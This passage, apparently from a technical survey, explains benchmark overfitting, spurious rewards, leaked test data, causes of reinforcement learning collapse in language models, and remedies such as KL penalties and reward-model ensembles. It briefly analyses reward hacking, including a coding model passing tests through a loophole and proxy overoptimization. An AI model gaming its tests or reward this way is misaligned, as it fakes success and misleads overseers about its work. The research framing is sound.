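Suppose the 500 questions have yes-or-no answers, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 random answer sheets. The best one again scores about 57 per cent. But the contestant can also reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, which brings the average for all the sheets to 51.8 per cent, and then choose the majority answer to each question. The small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 87 per cent. The contestant would still score 50 per cent on fresh questions.

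If k candidates are fixed in advance and scored on n questions, the expected inflation is at most √(ln k / 2n), or 8.3 points here. Inflation from the voting trick depends on k/n instead of the logarithm of k, so the benchmark has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions to keep the inflation down.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) began the modern theory of this problem. The same researchers proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can explore the training data freely but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. One version computes a result on both datasets. If the two values roughly agree, it returns the training value, which reveals very little about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with noise added. This protection eventually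 runs out, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar protection for competitions. Their leaderboard updates a contestant's score only if a new submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 4.5 points and a first sheet that scored 50 per cent, only about 2 per cent of later random sheets would cause an update, and after one did, almost none would cause another. The contestant could no longer tell which sheets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when contestants adapt fully to its feedback, and found that it worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

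Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of test examples required to keep the error within ε with M accounts is proportional to M/ε³, so halving the error requires eight times as many examples. These methods also require someone to withhold the test answers, but language-model developers can run public benchmarks themselves and check their scores as often as they like.

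### Overfitting on real benchmarks

The measured damage has sometimes been smaller than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested image classifiers on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original process. Researchers had reused both benchmarks for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

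Newer models had smaller drops than older ones, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new. If repeated use of the old tests had caused the drops, newer models should have had the largest ones, since their developers had the most results to build on. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their result is reassuring about adaptive overfitting, at least for image classifiers. But a lower score on new data may only mean that the new data are harder, which is a weakness of the fresh-data test.

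Selection is more direct on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses to their own prompt and a formula turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some providers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best, which is best-of-N applied to models instead of outputs. The paper simulated this with up to 50 variants. If 50 variants are equally good and the errors in their ratings are independent, the winner's rating will be 2.25 standard errors too high on average.

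Fresh votes would gradually correct that error, but not another problem the paper describes. The Arena showed proprietary models to users more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data for tuning their models to the Arena. The paper calls the result overfitting, but a model tuned to what Arena users like should do just as well with new votes from similar users, so by the fresh-data test the fault is in the proxy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's outputs are to typical users, not how the model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

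### Training on a single problem

Training a policy on one problem over and over can raise its accuracy on a broad benchmark, even though it would be expected to cause extreme overfitting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and used GRPO with eight responses per copy. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

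The model was already solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By step 1,860, its output on the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74 per cent on MATH-500. The gibberish is overfitting in the sense that it appeared only on the training problem. It also reflects a gap in the proxy, which checked the final answer but not the working.

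The untrained model could already reliably do every step of the problem except the final cube root, so this result doesn't mean that one problem contains as much mathematics as 1,209. Training with only a bonus for varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the gain from some examples, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset, to correcting the format of the answers.

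They also tried different reference answers to the sail problem. The dataset gave 12.8, and although the correct value is closer to 12.7, the error did no measurable harm. With a reference answer of 4, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 57.0 per cent, because the model could learn to give that wrong answer. With an absurd number that the model never guessed, accuracy reached 64.4 per cent, about the same as with no reward at all.

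The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the same problem raised accuracy from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent and the full set raised it to 43.2. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially designed problem worked better than natural ones.

Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, and selecting on the benchmark in this way inflates the result. If 100 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 74 per cent and independent errors, the best would score about 5 points too high. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar errors, so the inflation is probably smaller. It can't explain a gain of 38 points, but it could easily change which of two training sets scores a point higher.

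### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further by removing the useful information from the reward. They compared five rewards by training the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
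| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so the model can't have learned mathematics from it. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a behaviour from pretraining. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" before any RL raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models, and spurious rewards mostly failed to improve them.

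A random reward can reinforce a model's common habits when training uses clipping. The reward's advantages average out to zero, so without clipping the updates have no preferred direction. With clipping, once a token's ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, only updates that move it back toward 1 count. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Its ratio can still fall below 0.8, so it gets the upward correction but never the downward one, and common habits become more common. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

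Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this explanation. They derived limits on the size of the clipping bias and concluded that the bias provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone does not improve accuracy.

### Leaked questions and low baselines

Some of the gain may come from test questions that the model saw in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and still answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's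 pretraining data.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, using 700 for training and 300 for validation at each length. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed its performance. The experiment shows that spurious rewards do not help on every task, but it changed the task as well as removing the leak, and long arithmetic may offer less scope for the habits that helped on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results also fit the leakage explanation. Random rewards gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

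Leakage is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, but acknowledge that another team's random-reward runs did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model had learned to solve by reasoning would also meet that criterion.

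Low starting scores make the gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated what the models could do before training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3 per cent on MATH-500 with tuned settings, compared with Shao and colleagues' 49.4. The random-reward model's 70.8 per cent is a gain of 6.5 points over the higher figure, instead of 21.4 over the lower one. The two teams used different test settings, so this is only a rough correction. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7 per cent, which would reduce the 38-point gain from the single sail problem to about 22 points.

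In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements." They still advise researchers to test RL methods on several model families.

### Random seeds and small exams

Models usually sample their answers, so a model's score can change with the random seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The test has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

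In standardized tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7 per cent on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds. A team that reported the best of ten seeds would therefore gain about 7 points by luck. Averaging the ten runs reduces the standard error from seeds to about 1.5 points. The choice of the exam's 30 questions adds a further standard error of about 6.7 points for this model, which averaging does not reduce, though part of it cancels when two models take the same exam.

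Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published RL methods that started from this distilled model. They found no statistically significant improvement from Open-RS, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR did improve, by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025.

Other models improved only on the older exam. An RL method called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7 to 30.7 per cent on AIME 2024, but the trained model scored 7.8 per cent on AIME 2025, below the untrained model's 8.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting by RL. It could also arise if AIME 2024 problems leaked into the pretraining data. Given 60 per cent of each problem's text, the same Qwen model could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems exactly and none from AIME 2025. The newer exam was also harder for the untrained model, so the two exams are not quite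 samples from the same distribution.

Supervised fine-tuning generalized better in these tests. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a larger, stronger model, improved on the original Qwen model's score from 12.3 to 30.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 per cent on AIME 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from the stronger model's help.

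## Why do reinforcement learning runs break down?

A reinforcement learning run can improve a language model for hundreds of steps and then lose most of the gain. Engineers call this a collapse and watch for it by plotting a few quantities at every step. The reward is the average proxy score of the latest batch. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, so a spike means a batch is pushing the parameters unusually hard. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. A policy that picks between two tokens with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which falls to 0.06 if it picks one of them 99 per cent of the time.

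In a clear-cut collapse, the reward drops while the gradient norm and KL divergence spike, but other collapses give less warning. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The reward partly recovered, then fell again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. During the first decline, the KL divergence between successive policies stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm spiked only later.

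The cause is also hard to identify from the curves. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified the faults they encountered in large runs on Huawei's chips. The faults ranged from errors in copying parameters between programs to badly chosen optimizer settings. Different causes produced similar symptoms, and many faults appeared only after long training.

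Reinforcement learning was already fragile before anyone applied it to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that results on simulated control tasks depended heavily on random seeds and hyperparameters. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while training a simulated running robot. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other algorithms that had been earning similar rewards kept learning.

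In these collapses the proxy reward falls, so the optimizer has failed to increase the objective it was given, and a more accurate reward would not necessarily have helped. Overoptimization is a different failure, in which the proxy reward keeps rising but is the wrong objective.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Most training systems generate responses with one program and update the model with another. Common choices are vLLM, which generates text quickly, and FSDP, which computes gradients across many chips. Both programs load the same parameters, so with exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability.

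But computers round numbers, and the two programs add them in different orders. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose one program adds 0.003 to 1 and then adds another 0.003, rounding after each step. It gets 1 both times. If the other program adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. A token's probability depends on a vast number of such sums.

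The differences are usually small, but they can change a word. In one example from the same study of mismatch, the generation program wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", where the training program would have put a colon and a line break after "states". Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that for some tokens in a 32-billion-parameter model, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

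The mismatch matters because the policy gradient is an average over responses from the policy being trained, but the responses come from a slightly different policy. Small differences add up over a long response. If the two log-probabilities for each token differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the totals for a 5,000-token response typically differ by 0.01 × √5000 ≈ 0.71. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response then differ by a factor of about two.

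### The importance ratio

Training can correct for this by weighting each token by

ρ = probability in the training program / probability in the generation program

Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the generation program gives it 0.4. The token turns up in only 40 per cent of samples, and a weight of 1.25 restores its proper share. (PPO's ratio is different, because it compares the policy before and after an update.)

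The weights can be very large. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 would count 90 times, which makes the gradient noisy. Yao and colleagues therefore use truncated importance sampling (TIS), which replaces ρ with

min(ρ, C)

for some constant C. With C = 2, that token counts only twice. Their conference paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that TIS improves ordinary 16-bit training. It also lets developers generate responses with faster 8-bit arithmetic without losing performance.

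The correction is incomplete. Truncation gives too little weight to tokens whose ratios exceed the limit, and a token's ratio doesn't account for the text before it, which also came from the wrong policy. Multiplying all the token ratios in a response would correct both errors, but the product varies so much between responses that learning becomes slow.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that even a perfect correction improves the policy as the training program computes it, but users receive text from the generation program.

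### Removing the mismatch

The 2026 study tested whether the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. It introduced VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM when training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with REINFORCE.

The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The 1.7-billion-parameter model whose reward collapsed under GRPO also stayed stable with VeXact, at a reward of around 0.93. Since only the generation software differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself.

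The GRPO collapse occurred when the training program recomputed the old policy's probabilities for PPO's ratio. Taking them from the generation program instead led to a single decline to about 0.4, without comparable spikes in the loss. The researchers argue that an update can appear to improve the model because of rounding effects in the training program, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the generated text. To check this, they examined the first ten steps of another run and found that 17.3 per cent of tokens had a positive advantage but became less likely, or a negative advantage but became more likely. With VeXact there were no such tokens, which is surprising because shared parameters could cause some reversals even without a mismatch.

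Qi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for a number's range and 7 for its precision. FP16 uses 5 for range and 10 for precision, so its numbers near 1 are eight times closer together. In the earlier example, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. But FP16 has a smaller range. It can't represent numbers above about 65,000, and very small gradients round to zero unless the software scales them up first.

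They tested the change on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100 per cent. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 per cent accuracy in one training framework and 84 per cent in another before collapsing, and adding TIS raised the peaks only to 82 and 88 per cent. A correction based on whole responses prevented the collapse, but training was slow and accuracy reached 95 per cent. With FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99 per cent, and the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

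FP16 also gave more stable runs on models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters and on a model from the Llama family. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that its narrow range could cause trouble in extremely large models. VeXact shows that rounding does no harm if both programs round the same way, although Qi and colleagues call precision the root cause of the mismatch.

Precision also doesn't explain why the mismatch grows. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch increases with gradient noise during training, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse and suspected a bias in the optimization but did not identify it.

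### Objective-level hacking

Dong and colleagues propose such a bias. Let X be the amount that a token contributes to the surrogate objective. Training should average X over tokens drawn with the training program's probabilities, but the generation program supplies the tokens, and its probabilities are the training program's divided by ρ. For a single choice of token, the average that training actually uses is

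average of X/ρ = average of X + Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where all the averages on both sides use the training program's probabilities. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The formula holds because 1/ρ has an average of exactly 1. For whole responses it is an approximation.

Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B equal probabilities, while the generation program gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If A contributes 1 and B contributes −1, the true average is zero, but the average over generated tokens is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, all of which comes from the covariance term. An optimizer can therefore raise the objective by favouring tokens that the generation program produces too often.

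Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. The reward can be completely correct, because the error enters when the training code turns rewards into a surrogate objective. They argue that following the false signal moves the model toward parameters for which the two programs disagree more, which strengthens the signal. This last step needs experimental evidence. The formula alone doesn't prove it, because the values of ρ are fixed during an update, so the gradient contains no direct incentive to increase the mismatch.

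Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result far more than the rounding itself does. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of ρ across tokens.

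Adding TIS to GRPO slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved the validation score. TIS changes only the weights in the objective, not either program, so this result supports the idea that a biased objective drives the growth. But the mismatch still grew, which suggested that the growth also had another source.

That source appears to be clipping, which developers use to keep training stable. When PPO's ratio for a token leaves the permitted range, clipping can reduce the token's weight to zero. Dong and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.8 and set the upper limit to 1.2, 1.24 or 1.28. The mismatch grew faster when the upper limit was tighter. They compared only three settings, but a method meant to stabilize training would be expected to have the opposite effect.

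The researchers then took a setup in which the mismatch had not been growing abnormally and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow, faster for larger multipliers, and the model's performance declined irreversibly. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Random weights that averaged 1 and were unrelated to the tokens did not make it grow. This is the paper's best evidence for a causal link, because it distinguishes the effect of a consistent bias from that of random noise.

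Unlikely tokens had the largest mismatches, and their average ρ drifted further from 1 as training continued. Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the weights, which then increase the mismatch. They use this loop to explain why returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent a collapse. A simpler explanation is that the setup was still faulty and caused the same failure again.

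The effect was much weaker in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Over the same number of steps, the mismatch rose by 88 per cent in the mixture-of-experts model and by 2 per cent in the dense one, which had 7 billion parameters. Dense models can still collapse, as one did in the 1.7-billion-parameter run, and Dong and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

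### Clipping whole responses

The stable setup that they distorted was Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. GSPO replaces PPO's separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

s = (new probability of the response / old probability)^(1/length)

All the tokens in a response then have the same weight, and clipping keeps or drops the response as a whole. The limits on s are narrow, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens, and an update has made one of them 1.5 times as likely and left the rest unchanged. Then s = 1.5^(1/1000) ≈ 1.00041, so GSPO drops the whole response, while GRPO would drop only that one token.

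In Dong and colleagues' runs, GSPO clipped 8 to 16 per cent and token-level clipping less than 0.4 per cent, yet GSPO did not cause the abnormal growth. Uneven weights within a response therefore seem to matter more than the amount of clipping.

Zheng and colleagues developed GSPO because GRPO was unstable on mixture-of-experts models. After each update, about 10 per cent of the experts the model used for the same response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate wildly. GRPO converged normally only if the software reused the old policy's choice of experts, which GSPO did not require. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a similar way to address the mismatch between the generation and training programs, by recording the experts used in generation and replaying them in training.

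The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than the experimental one. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio can't correct a distribution because it is based on a single sample, but the ratio is right on average and a batch contains many samples. GSPO's own ratio isn't a true correction either. In the example, the response has become 1.5 times as likely, but GSPO uses a ratio of 1.0004.

### Length penalties

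Even with well-matched software, a small change to the reward can destabilize GRPO. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In some runs, wrong answers also received a length-dependent penalty, weighted by β. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average token count.

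| Step | No penalty, first seed | No penalty, second seed | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

Runs with β at 0.05 and 0.10 collapsed too. Even a penalty of 0.01 can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, and the penalty takes 0.004 from half of them and 0.006 from the other half. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.001, cancels out the size of β, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right.

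Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. Among 11 reward designs, those with a continuous penalty of this kind consistently collapsed. The runs in the table are weaker evidence. All three with the penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it, and if every run had an even chance of collapsing, those three would all collapse one time in eight. The paper's formula also conflicts with the explanation, because as written it penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Groups in which every answer is right may matter more, because they are common at 88.8 per cent accuracy and the division magnifies their brevity bonus in the same way.

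Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, training with β = 0.01 lowered the model's average reward on the test problems, so the model was not exploiting the brevity bonus there. The average was about 0.89 or more at the start and at most 0.658 × 1.3 ≈ 0.86 after the collapse.

### Control tokens in tool use

A model that uses tools has to write control tokens, which mark the start of a tool call or the end of a turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on tasks that require several tool calls. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward suddenly dropped to almost nothing, while its KL divergence spiked and stayed high.

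At first the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in the replies. Eventually it produced little more than a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn. Only a complete, successful interaction earned a positive reward, so once every attempt failed, there was little training signal to correct the model.

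The model remained fairly stable on tests that used a different prompt format, which suggests that it could still use tools after the collapse. Supervised fine-tuning on tool use before RL prevented the collapse in this model. The other model, with 1.7 billion parameters, performed much better after the same fine-tuning but still sometimes collapsed.

### Loss of entropy

A run can also stall without crashing because the policy has stopped trying anything new. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) analyses this through the covariance between a choice's log-probability and its advantage. If likely choices tend to have high advantages, training makes them even more likely and entropy falls. For example, when a policy's success rate on a question with two possible answers rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its entropy falls from 0.50 to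 0.20 nats. If the right answer starts out unlikely, entropy rises at first, for instance from 0.50 to 0.69 nats as the success rate goes from 20 to 50 per cent.

When entropy is close to zero, the answers in a group are nearly identical and get the same score, so GRPO has no training signal. This is harmless if the policy has settled on the right answer, but a policy that has settled on a wrong one may never sample anything better.

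Variety can disappear even among equally good answers. Suppose outputs A and B both earn 1, output C earns 0, and their probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With exact gradient ascent and a separate parameter for each output, A has risen to 78 per cent and B has fallen to 21 by the time C reaches 1 per cent. When C reaches 0.1 per cent, A is at 90 and B at 10. A gains on B, although both earn the same reward, because the gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its probability and A started out more probable.

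The average-reward objective does nothing to preserve variety, but whether variety is lost also depends on the optimizer. Natural policy gradient, for instance, would keep A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 3. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) therefore go too far in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* when they argue that the objective causes the loss of variety whatever the optimizer. Still, developers who want variety have to reward it. Sinha and colleagues do this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In a simple grid task with several equally good destinations, GRPO sent most attempts to one of them, and the modified version reached them all.

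### Rewards without correct answers

Label-free training has no answer key, so it rewards each response for matching the model's own most common answer. Shao and colleagues found that this raised a Qwen model's benchmark score by 27.1 points. With longer training, however, the reward approaches its maximum of 1 while accuracy falls, and the model may end up giving the same answer to every problem. The optimizer is still working properly, because identical answers always agree and therefore earn the full reward.

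The collapse depends on the number of training problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites an earlier finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding explains this with a model in which each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems also share one that pushes every answer the same way. With N problems, each separate parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives signals from all of them. More problems therefore give a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers become firm. The critical number is roughly

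N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and G = 0.51, collapse begins at about 225 problems. Halving λ raises that to about 900.

Simulations of the model confirmed the formula. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual Transformer runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

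### Predictable scaling

Some long runs are stable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. With stable recipes, the score on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, rising quickly and then levelling off. They fitted such a curve to the early part of a run and successfully predicted its performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

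Reinforcement learning runs on language models therefore don't have to collapse. The recipe that scaled best used a truncated importance ratio and computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, both of which address the mismatch. Qi and colleagues note that higher precision in the final layer was not enough to prevent collapse in other experiments, so the result probably depends on the whole recipe.

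The curve predicts a proxy score, and the prediction holds only if the run stays stable. A curve fitted to the first 280 steps of the 30-billion-parameter vLLM run would have predicted further improvement, but only the matching VeXact run kept improving.

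## What keeps optimization within the proxy's useful range?

Fixes for training–inference mismatch bring the surrogate objective closer to the proxy score, but even a stable run produces the wrong behavior if the proxy is flawed. To address the gap between intention and proxy score, developers can limit how far training moves the policy toward outputs that the proxy may overrate, or they can improve the proxy.

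### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, into regions where a reward model's errors are usually larger. It does not correct the proxy's errors. Early stopping does much the same by ending the run sooner, and Gao and colleagues found the two nearly interchangeable.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference data. With a single reward model, PPO stopped overoptimizing only when the penalty coefficient β reached 0.2, and the policy's final gold score was then significantly lower.

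Early stopping requires someone to judge fresh outputs during the run by a better standard than the proxy. With 200 pairwise judgments per checkpoint, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a real fall of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Using 2,000 judgments reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points but takes ten times the work. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't need these judgments, but it requires developers to already have an upper limit on the proxy's error.

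### Why many RLVR recipes drop the penalty

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current recipes set the penalty coefficient β to zero, and cites three from 2025. The usual reasons are that a rule-based checker stays reliable as the policy changes, and that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation. The penalty also hinders a policy that must write very differently from its starting point to reason well.

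The risk comes from exploits that the checker cannot distinguish from honest solutions. Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly in 10 per cent of attempts and passes the tests through a loophole once in 100,000 attempts. Because both earn the same reward, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so honest solutions remain 10,000 times as common as exploits at any positive β. When β is zero, a policy that always uses the loophole earns the same reward as one that always solves the problem honestly, and which one results depends on the course of training.

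This protection depends on the model being able to pass honestly. Suppose instead that every honest attempt fails and the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the exploit about 2 per cent of the time. With β at 0.04, the formula multiplies the exploit's starting odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and the optimal policy uses it almost always.

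Li and colleagues studied how small transformers trained on artificial sequences choose among tokens that earn the same reward. In the starting model, this choice depended on the earlier text. Reinforcement learning left these preferences almost unchanged when the penalty coefficient β was 0.04 or higher. Without the penalty, policy-gradient methods settled on one token from each equally rewarded group, whatever the earlier text. For GRPO, the shift between these two behaviors occurred somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. Open language models trained with GRPO also drifted from their original preferences without the penalty and returned to them with it.

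Such drift is harmless if developers have no preference among the outputs, but it is a problem if they rely on the starting model for something the reward leaves out, such as readable explanations. A penalty that preserves such qualities also preserves the starting model's bad habits.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Combining their scores can correct the part of the proxy's error that differs between models. The table shows three responses scored by three models, with the scores combined in different ways.

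| Response | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 0.2, 0.3, 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Padded answer that all three overrate | 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

Between the first two responses, the mean selects the bad one because one model's large error outweighs the other two models' accurate scores. Using the lowest score selects the good one, as does subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. But all three rules rank the padded answer above the good one, because the models all give it similarly high scores.

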